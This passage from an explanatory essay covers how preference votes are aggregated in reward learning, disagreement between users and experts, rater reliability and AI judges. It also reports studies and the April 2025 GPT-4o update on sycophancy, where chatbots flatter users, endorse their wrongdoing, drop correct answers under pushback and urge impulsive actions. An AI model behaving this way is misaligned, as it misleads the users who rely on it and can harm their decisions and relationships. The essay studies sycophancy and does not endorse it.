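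Xiao and colleagues defend standard training on this second point by showing that it follows majorities when only one person judges each pair. Their result doesn't rebut Ge and colleagues, though, because it treats the answers as a fixed list and leaves out the limits that shared features impose. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, richer features let a model distinguish more answers but also expose more majority cycles, which no set of scores can fit. In the paper's experiments, which included three real preference datasets, an intermediate number of features often gave the best overall fit.

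Researchers constructed all these failures of unanimity for proofs, which don't show how often a working reward model reverses a unanimous preference. Many human judges rarely all agree anyway. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when a developer replaces the judges with a few written principles, because an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful than another could get the higher score.

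### Votes hide how much people care

A vote records which answer someone prefers, and not by how much. Suppose that each of the 100 users in the first crowd could put a value between 0 and 1 on getting each answer:

| Users | Flattering | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 49 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.355 | 0.696 |

The flattering answer, which the majority prefers, delivers about half the average benefit of the frank one. The 51 lose very little if they get the frank answer, while the 49 lose a great deal if they get the flattering one. But the same 51–49 vote could come from a crowd in which the 51 value the flattering answer at 0.9 and the frank one at 0.1, and the 49 value them at 0.5 and 0.6. The flattering answer would then have the higher average benefit, 0.704 compared with 0.345. A rule that uses only the vote between these two answers cannot distinguish the two crowds.

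People's inconsistency helps a little. Someone who barely prefers one answer will sometimes pick the other, while someone who cares strongly will rarely do so. Researchers model this by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to each person separately, so that the probability of picking answer y over answer z is

σ(η × (value of y − value of z)),

where η measures how sharply people distinguish between answers. In the table's crowd, η = 5 means that each of the 51 picks flattery only 62% of the time, while each of the 49 picks the frank answer 98% of the time. The frank answer then wins 67% of the votes. With η = 50 people hardly ever waver, and flattery wins again with 50.7%. The more reliably people vote for what they prefer, the less their votes reveal about how much they care.

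### How much benefit can a rule lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) use this model in *Distortion of AI Alignment* to measure how much benefit a rule can lose. A rule's distortion is the highest average benefit that any choice of answers could achieve, divided by the average benefit the rule achieves, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that the rule may achieve only half the possible benefit.

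If each person makes one comparison and there are many answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

This happens because the curve σ flattens out, so votes understate strong preferences. With η = 5, a difference in value of 0.1 moves the probability of someone's choice 12 percentage points away from an even split. A difference of 1, ten times as large, moves it only 49 points, about four times as far.

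For example, suppose there are hundreds of answers, one of which is special. Twenty people in every 100 value the special answer at 1 and the rest at 0. The other 80 value the special answer at 0 and the rest at 0.1. The special answer has an average value of 0.20 and every other answer 0.08, yet every contest comes out almost exactly even. The votes reveal almost nothing about which answer is special, so a rule can do little better than pick at random, and the average value of its pick is lower than the special answer's by a factor of about 2.5.

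Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. It wins at least half of its comparisons even against the policy that would bring the most benefit, so it can fall behind that policy only as far as the flattening of the curve allows. Borda's winner has only done well against the pool of answers. Gölz and colleagues therefore have to compare it with the best answer indirectly, through the pool, which weakens the guarantee by the same factor twice.

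| Sharpness η | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible distortion (Nash learning) | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Borda's true worst case is somewhere below the limit in the last column, but for large η it is at least about η, which is twice the optimum. These figures apply to standard RLHF if nothing limits how far it can move from the original model.

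Gölz and colleagues found that, with the usual penalty for drift, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η. In their example, judges mostly compare answers A and B with a popular answer C, which the original model almost never gives. A tiny group loves B, while everyone else loves C and mildly likes A. The tiny group's enthusiasm lets B beat C slightly more often than A does, so B scores higher than A. The drift penalty keeps the chatbot from switching to C, so it picks B, which almost nobody wants. Nash learning keeps its guarantee here, but direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as RLHF.

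Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this exponential loss is not inherent in RLHF. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The loss in the example arises because judges constantly see C, which the original model hardly ever produces. Oko and colleagues analyse RLHF with a cap on extreme scores and find, in a representative case, a distortion of roughly η × B. Here B limits the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the original model's output. If no answer is more than 100 times as common in one as in the other, B is about 4.6. When the frequencies match for every answer, the distortion is within a constant factor of the optimum.

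The reply largely holds for the usual recipe, in which the developer samples answers from the model about to be trained. It holds less well when the developer reuses comparisons from another model. Public leaderboards face a similar problem. Gölz and colleagues point out that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. They add that, for some uneven patterns of this kind, there is no limit to how much less useful the top model could be than another model on the list.

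These are all worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then checked the results against ratings they had held back. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28.

Their method reduced that figure to 1.08 by giving different groups different answers. If half of users value only answer A and half value only answer B, any policy that treats all users the same gives them an average value of 0.5, while a chatbot that knows each user's group can give them 1. The method learns one policy for many overlapping groups, and the amount of data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups. If a group's members share a favourite answer that the drift limit allows, the distortion for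 that group approaches 1. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the earlier limit still applies.

### Asking better questions

Asking each person for two comparisons can reveal a strong minority preference that one comparison would miss. If everyone compares the special answer that 20 people love with two ordinary answers, those 20 will nearly always choose it both times. Assuming people make the two choices independently, the special answer wins both comparisons with about 31% of users, whereas an ordinary answer compared with two other ordinary answers wins both with 25%. This difference identifies the special answer, even though each comparison on its own is still evenly split.

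This works only if the rule keeps each person's votes together. Standard RLHF and Nash learning pool all the comparisons, so their worst-case distortion stays at or above the old limit however many comparisons each person makes. Halpern and colleagues survey methods that use the information about which votes came from the same person. Under certain conditions on how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the types of voter and how common each type is. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can achieve something similar, and the time someone takes to choose may also indicate how much they care.

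A developer could also ask for ratings directly. Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, so a rule that adds up ratings can satisfy independence. Removing the refusal from the list, for example, doesn't change the averages of 0.355 and 0.696. But this assumes that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's, which no questionnaire can establish. People can also exaggerate their ratings, a problem related to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem on strategic voting.

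Asking judges more questions doesn't solve the problem of limited features, which arises even when the developer knows every judge's preference on every pair, as Ge and colleagues assume. It also can't determine which answers count as near-duplicates, or resolve Sen's conflict between Ann's and Ben's rights and their shared preference.

The developer also has to decide what to maximise. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but someone who cares about the worst-off users will choose the first. Even a developer who knows every user's values exactly still has to decide whether to give the worst-off users extra weight.

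## How often do users and experts disagree?

All the ballots so far came from users. Learning what would change if experts voted instead requires both groups to judge the same pairs of answers, and few public datasets have such judgments. In PRISM, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, only one participant judges each conversation. HelpSteer2, a dataset for training reward models, contains combined scores with no record of who gave them.

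MultiPref is an exception. It contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six AI models. Two crowd workers and two experts who had passed a screening judged each pair on a five-point scale. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used these judgements to measure how often the two groups disagree.

### The same answers, judged by both groups

A group of two judges has a majority only if both agree. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of the comparisons. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons (27.6%) where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts.

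The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these. On 9.2% they chose opposite winners, and on the other 14.4% one group called a tie while the other picked a winner.

These rates depend heavily on how a researcher treats split pairs of judges. If every split counts as a tie, the groups choose opposite winners in 2.5% of all comparisons, which is the same 265 or so comparisons as before divided by a larger total. If a split instead goes to answer A whenever one of the two judges chose it, the rate rises to 29.8%. Judges in this dataset preferred B far more often than A, so giving the splits to A creates many conflicts with the other group's votes for B.

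Jha regards 9.2% as a minimum, because comparisons on which each group agrees internally are probably the easier ones. It's less clear how much of the 9.2% is due to expertise. Suppose users and experts had identical tastes, and 80% of each group preferred answer A. Two people from the same group would both choose A 64% of the time and both choose B 4% of the time. Both groups would then be unanimous in 46% of comparisons, and they would choose opposite answers in about 11% of those. Chance alone can therefore produce a rate as high as Jha's.

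Jha's second dataset comes from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. The two groups of judges were the benchmark's authors and recruited experts, so neither consisted of ordinary users. In the 246 cases where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time, almost the same rate as in MultiPref. The questions and models were different, so this isn't a clean test. Still, an expert–user disagreement rate means little until someone compares it with the rate between two groups of the same kind.

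### How well do experts agree with one another?

Raw agreement rates look better than they are. OpenAI's InstructGPT project reported that its judges agreed 72–77% of the time, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) points out that this figure makes no allowance for chance. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If guessing would produce 50% agreement, an actual rate of 75% gives a kappa of 0.5, halfway between guessing and perfect agreement.

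Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three experts, all co-authors of the study, scored the conversations on 21 questions across four datasets. The median kappa, using a version that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.58 between two experts and 0.33 between the experts and the crowd. The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts did on 18 of the 21 questions.

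In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive. One crowd worker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions, a third thought it encouraged them to say more, and a fourth thought it showed understanding. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, also found that experts agreed with one another much more than lay raters did.

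However, expert agreement varied a lot between questions. It was 0.77 on how much practical advice the supporter gave, which a reader can more or less point to in the text, but only 0.29 on whether a reply communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings.

Experts can also disagree badly where mistakes are most dangerous. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to practise with a scoring guide together for 90 minutes, then rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. Reliability, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight criteria. By the usual convention, anything below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting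 suicidal thoughts.

Much of this disagreement came from consistent differences in standards, such as how the AI should make its limits clear. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the system was an AI and not a professional. A second psychiatrist was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The second gave 170 answers a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging a 2 and a 4 produces a 3, which matches neither standard. Hiring more psychiatrists would show how common each standard is but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

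The study probably overstates how much typical psychiatrists disagree, because the researchers chose three with different specialities and approaches. Reliability also falls when the answers are of similar quality, because there is little real variation to detect. The psychiatrists' scores were on average only about half a point from their shared mean. But a ranking has to separate answers of similar quality, so low reliability is a problem even when the scores are close.

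People also change their own judgments when asked again. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals, and collected some of the scores again about three months later. Of these, 37.5% were unchanged and the rest moved by one point. The sample may have been tiny, because the reported percentages would fit as few as eight scores. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten users repeated their own comparisons of chatbot answers after three days. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Some of the disagreement between users and experts must come from this inconsistency.

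### Why the ranking of models stayed the same

Jha ranked the six MultiPref models by the experts' verdicts and then by the crowd workers' verdicts, and the two rankings were identical. The same was true of the six models in MT-Bench.

A model's rank depends on its win rate, which in MultiPref is an average over roughly 3,500 comparisons. When the groups disagree about a pair, one model gains credit and the other loses it. These changes largely cancel out unless one group consistently favours a particular model.

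The disagreements didn't cancel completely. Replacing the experts with the crowd shifted the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models in the ranking swap places only if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. That difference had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, while the gaps between neighbours were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha calculates that the closest pair had a 38% chance of swapping, though they didn't swap.

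More models in the same range would have smaller gaps. Jha estimated the effect by spreading them evenly and assuming that their shifts follow a bell curve:

| Models in the ranking | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one changes place |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

With ten models, each of the nine pairs of neighbours has about a 19.5% chance of swapping. The chance that none of them swaps is roughly 0.805⁹, or 14%, so the chance that at least one pair swaps is about 86%.

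Jha trusts these estimates partly because a second method also gave 28% for six models. That method drew new samples of comparisons from MultiPref and counted how often the two groups' rankings differed. But this agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the 28% in the table assumes equal gaps of 4 points, and four of the five real gaps were below 3. The same formula gives about 60% for the real gaps. The 86% is therefore rough, but closely spaced models do swap more easily.

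On a leaderboard with hundreds of models, such as Arena's, some change in the ranking is almost certain. Most swaps would be between models of nearly equal strength, so they matter little to a customer choosing between them. Disagreement matters more to a developer who wants to know which of two answers is better, because many preferences on individual prompts can reverse while the ranking of models stays stable. Jha suspects that reward models inherit these reversals, but tested only AI judges.

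### How many people should judge each answer?

MultiPref's two judges per group are enough to rank a few models, but they reveal little about the population's view of any one pair of answers. If 60% of all users prefer the frank answer to the flattering one, the majority of a random sample will also prefer it 65% of the time with three users, 75% with eleven and 98% with 101. With the 51–49 split from the first crowd, a developer would need nearly 7,000 users to identify the majority's choice 95% of the time.

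Every extra judge on one pair uses money that could have paid for a judgement on another. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this trade-off at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research. They used a simulation:

1. They fitted it to five sets of human labels, covering matters such as whether a comment was toxic or a chatbot conversation was safe.
2. They created two imaginary AI models. The first gave each label as often as people did, and the second did the same with some random noise mixed in.
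3. They varied the number of items and the number of raters per item, and checked when a statistical test could tell that the first model was better.

The best split of the budget depended mainly on how they scored the models. One method checked whether a model's most common label matched the most common human label. Another measured how closely the model reproduced the full spread of human opinion. These are the smallest budgets that worked for three of the datasets, at one level of noise:

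| Human labels | Matching the majority | Matching the spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive text | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |

More raters help to measure how divided people are, because one or two votes can't show whether the split is 60–40 or 90–10. They don't help much with the majority score, because as the number of ratings per item grows, the noisy model's most common label also tends to be right, and its score approaches the better model's.

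Korn and Welty (2026) warn in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. That advice is right for measuring the range of opinion, but one or two raters per item gave the best result for matching the majority in four of the five datasets. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found that rankings of systems were steadier with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents.

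The small budgets in the last column also limit how many items can be tested. At 140 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only seven items. Seven may be enough to compare two imaginary models whose flaws are the same across topics, but a real chatbot might be frank about medicine and flattering about essays. Pandita and colleagues could not afford to collect new data to test their recommendations.

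Their simulation also treated every rating as if it came from a different person. Real judges usually rate many items, and a strict judge is strict on all of them, so adding items for the same judge doesn't average out the strictness. In a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) kept track of the batches in which people had rated the toxic comments. The number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 on several measures, including agreement with the majority.

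### Do AI judges side with users or experts?

Developers who use language models as judges often justify this by reporting how often the model agrees with people. Jha tested whether it matters which people they mean. Three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, each judged a sample of 2,500 MultiPref comparisons:

| AI judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference |
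|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

All three outside judges agreed more with the crowd than with the experts. This suggests that the crowd and the experts really did judge differently, because two groups with the same habits should match an outside judge about equally often.

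The judges' lean towards the crowd is small compared with their own inconsistency. When Jha swapped the order of the answers, the judges reversed their choice on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of comparisons. The table leaves out those comparisons. When all comparisons are included, the lean shrinks to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and for two of the judges it is no larger than the margin of error.

The format of the verdict mattered even more. Jha had one judge repeat 500 comparisons, giving its verdict as a single symbol instead of a short structured record. The new verdicts matched the earlier ones only 47.2% of the time. 146 verdicts switched from A to B, and 3 switched from B to A.

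Jha doesn't know why the judges lean towards the crowd. Their developers may have trained them on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha had no access to the training data to check this.

In the study of empathic communication, the AI judges agreed with the experts more closely than the crowd did. Kumar and colleagues found a median kappa of 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, compared with 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. Two experts reached only 0.58 with each other. The researchers compared the model with the median of three experts' scores, which is a steadier target than one expert's, so the model's 0.60 doesn't mean that it was better than an expert.

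The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Kumar and colleagues gave the model written definitions of good empathic communication and three sample conversations with expert scores. Jha mentions no such guidance, and asked for an overall preference rather than answers to specific questions. So an AI judge's leaning may depend largely on its instructions.

Coaching has limits, though. Lin and colleagues tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, reproduce individual experts' scores for business proposals. Without coaching, it matched the exact score 2% to 34% of the time, depending on the expert. With the best method for each expert, it still matched only 23% to 46% of the time. One method edited the model using facts about an expert's background, and adding the expert's own written criteria made the results worse for seven of the nine experts.

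Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also note that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may be rationalisations. A larger model might have used the criteria better. The model did much better on technical validity than on innovativeness, which is harder to judge from the text of a proposal.

### Who is right?

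A developer can't tell from a disagreement rate which group to follow. If doctors and users preferred opposite answers in 9 of every 100 comparisons like the one about blood pressure tablets, the users might have missed a medical error each time, or the doctors might have preferred answers so cold that patients would stop reading.

A whole crowd can prefer the wrong drug dose, so high agreement doesn't show that a preference is correct. The psychiatrists' low reliability also doesn't show that any of them was wrong, since each applied a defensible standard.

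To find out who is right, a developer needs evidence from outside the vote. This could be clinical trials for the blood pressure tablets, or the judgement of the person who received the support for empathy. In one of the datasets that Kumar and colleagues used, people who had described a problem also rated how the reply made them feel. On six of the nine questions, the crowd's scores were closer to these ratings than the experts' scores were, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11.

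This may mean that crowd workers are better at predicting how a reply feels to the person who gets it. Kumar and colleagues suggest another explanation, that both recipients and crowd workers gave generous scores out of politeness. Even if crowd workers did predict the feeling better, a reply that comforts someone today may be bad advice.

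## Why do users sometimes prefer answers that experts reject?

A user may prefer an answer that an expert rejects because the user can't check its claims, judges it before seeing how the advice turns out, likes being agreed with, or wants something different from what the expert wants. The user may also know something about their own life that the expert doesn't. These causes need different remedies. For example, a pharmacist's note would help a patient who doesn't know that garlic capsules can't replace blood pressure tablets, but it would do little for a patient who knows this and wants encouragement anyway.

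### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

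OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes involving the model's memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new signal was therefore a likely contributor, but OpenAI didn't isolate it as the cause.

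Before the launch, the company had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- **Automated tests** generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used in deciding on a launch tracked sycophancy.
- **An A/B test**, in which a small number of users tried the new version, suggested that they liked it. OpenAI looked at their thumbs-up rates, their choices between paired answers and how much they used the model.
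- **Expert testers** inside the company spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The expert testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a vague unease. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

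In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, Willison (2025) considered the company's biggest mistake to be letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers. That is a fair reading of this case, but people are discussing the case because it went wrong. OpenAI did not report how many earlier updates had felt slightly off to someone and turned out fine, so we can't tell how reliable such a feeling is.

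The testers were also unusual experts. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who have absorbed its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. They are more like Coyne's judges who stand in for the developer than like a doctor checking a dose. Their advantage over users was probably that they could compare many answers. A user who is told that their business plan is brilliant can't tell whether the model gives everyone the same praise, but a tester who tries twenty plans soon finds out.

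OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It set no threshold for how much unease would stop a launch.

### Chatbots still lean towards the user

Later measurements suggest that the industry has neither fixed sycophancy nor made it much worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 54 models from eight companies 60 standard messages, in each of which a person described a decision and which way they were leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Among models released since 2024, there was only a small upward trend, which could easily be due to chance.

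Models also still change their answers when users push back. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on questions that invite common misconceptions, with a simulated user who kept pushing for a different answer. With no special instructions, the model's accuracy was 59.6%. Instructions to put accuracy above agreement raised it to 81.9%, and instructions to put agreement first lowered it to 8.7%. A developer can therefore change this behaviour a great deal with a few lines of instructions, though users may not welcome the change.

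### Users may not notice the problem

People recognise blatant flattery when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones.

Quiet agreement is harder to see. *What Users Cannot See* looked at 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice. The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer each post once with no persona, once as the writer's close friend, and once as the writer's licensed therapist. Two other AI models then rated almost 9,000 answers for soothing (comforting the person), reframing (offering another way to see the situation), and endorsement (agreeing with the person's own account of what happened or who was to blame).

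The table shows how each persona changed the answers compared with no persona, in standard deviations. The last column shows the average helpfulness rating, from 0 to 4, that ordinary people gave a sample of the answers.

| Persona | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsement | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 2.73 |
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 | 2.87 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 | 2.78 |

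The friend persona took the writer's side more often and the therapist persona less often, but people found them about equally helpful. The 94 raters did notice some differences, since they guessed the persona correctly 48% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

Two raters with clinical training coded 60 of the same answers as the ordinary raters. Both saw endorsement in 30 instances, but a majority of the ordinary raters saw it in only 18 of these, or 60%. When both clinical raters saw soothing, a majority of the ordinary raters also saw it 86% of the time. The ordinary raters' form asked specifically about endorsement, so people who are only choosing the better answer may miss it even more often.

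With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The clinical raters also found endorsement hard to judge. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.40 for endorsement, compared with 0.80 for soothing. Endorsement isn't always a fault, because a person who complains of unfair treatment may be right. The researchers measured what the answers contained, not their effects on readers.

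Still, the raters can't have liked the friend's answers for taking their side, because they were reading about strangers' problems. Either they didn't notice the endorsement or they noticed and didn't mind. The 12 missed instances support the first explanation but don't rule out the second.

### Users like agreement, up to a point

The best-known experiments on flattering answers are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Across 11 models, AI affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

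They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read one reply, which either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an approving or a disapproving chatbot, over eight turns. These are the effects of approval compared with disapproval:

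| Experiment | Feeling in the right (1–7) | Willingness to make amends (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like style | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who had received approval from the chatbot apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval. Yet people rated the approving replies 9–15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back for similar advice. Some called the approving chatbot "objective" or "fair".

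In the first experiment, a warm, humanlike style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so the effect came from the reply's agreement with them rather than its friendliness. Telling people that the reply came from an AI didn't reduce the effect.

However, Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less so. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral chatbot in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective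 less than a neutral conversation did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but the result is a reason for caution about the size of the effects they found.

The two teams agree on what people prefer. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them, and then choose which to continue with. Participants chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

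Other experiments suggest that users' preference for sycophancy has a limit. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini and another 198 use it for feedback on emails they had written. Each person got one of four versions: the ordinary model, one told to put accuracy first, a mildly sycophantic one or a strongly sycophantic one. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the ordinary model. With about 50 people per version in each study, the experiments could have missed a modest difference.

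In a much larger sample, Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly disliked extra flattery. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, sharing it with a stranger and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some to one with an added instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning, and some to no chatbot. On a five-point scale, people rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

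These findings are compatible if, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, people want a certain amount of agreement and ordinary chatbots already supply about that much. In that case, a developer would gain nothing by adding flattery but would lose votes by removing it. This is less alarming than an endless race towards flattery, but it puts frank answers at a disadvantage because they have to compete with what people are used to.

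The setting probably matters too, because someone dividing an investment has less pride at stake than someone who has just fallen out with their sister. The blood pressure question falls between the two, because it has a medical answer but the user has already acted and is asking for approval ("Smart move, right?").

### What flattering advice does to decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann also found that ordinary chatbots did more good than most researchers expected. Without a chatbot, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about one standard deviation apart in their final choices. The ordinary chatbot shrank this gap by about a fifth, even though it favoured arguments on the user's side. It also made people more accurate on questions that had a correct answer. Apparently it still mentioned enough points that people had overlooked to help them.

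The researchers had asked 249 specialists in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result, and 82.3% wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further apart. Experts, like users, can misjudge flattery, and expertise in a field doesn't guarantee that someone can predict how an answer will affect its reader.

Nearly all of the narrowing disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot. It also tended to improve accuracy less, while raising people's confidence in their choices more. Yet people rated it less than a tenth of a point lower. A developer who relied on those ratings would need thousands of conversations to learn which chatbot was better, and still wouldn't know how much the difference mattered.

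### Users judge before the results are in

People usually rate an answer or choose between two within minutes of reading them, but the consequences may take months to appear. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, take over their moral judgements or lead them to act against their own values. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, most commonly because the AI validated what the user already believed. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially harmful exchanges more often than average.

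In some conversations, users came back to say they regretted following the AI's advice. Others must have regretted it and never said so. Users' approving clicks go into the training data, but their later regret usually isn't recorded, so a reward model can't learn from it.

A longer study can detect some effects that immediate ratings miss. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. After each session, people with the sycophantic chatbot reported feeling better and more understood than those with the neutral one. Over the three weeks, however, they were less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, although they spent just as much time with other people. The difference is small and comes from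 an exploratory measure, so it needs to be replicated. But a developer who collected only session ratings would have seen the benefits and missed the lower social satisfaction.

Later votes are better than immediate ones when the user can observe the result, as with a recipe or a repair, but may be no better when they can't. The patient who switched to garlic capsules will probably still feel fine after a month and would give the flattering answer another thumbs-up, because only a blood pressure reading would show the mistake.

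### Users may want something else, or know something more

Someone who describes a bad week may want comfort rather than advice. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 391 people rated a sycophantic chatbot higher than a neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but about the same for practical information. A person who picks the sycophantic chatbot for comfort and an expert who scores only its advice are judging different things, so the person's choice is not an error about the advice.

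Users disagree about flattery from AI. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) studied online discussions of ChatGPT's flattery. About 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concerns, often that the model failed to push back when people were making bad decisions. But one person reported that validation from the AI had brought somebody real benefits for their mental health and life. One anecdote can't show how common such benefits are, but it illustrates that a person can recognise flattery, weigh it up and still want it.

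People don't always approve of their own preference for answers that agree with them, though. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Someone who asks for the truth and then marks down the chatbot that provides it has two conflicting preferences, which doesn't show that their values differ from an expert's.

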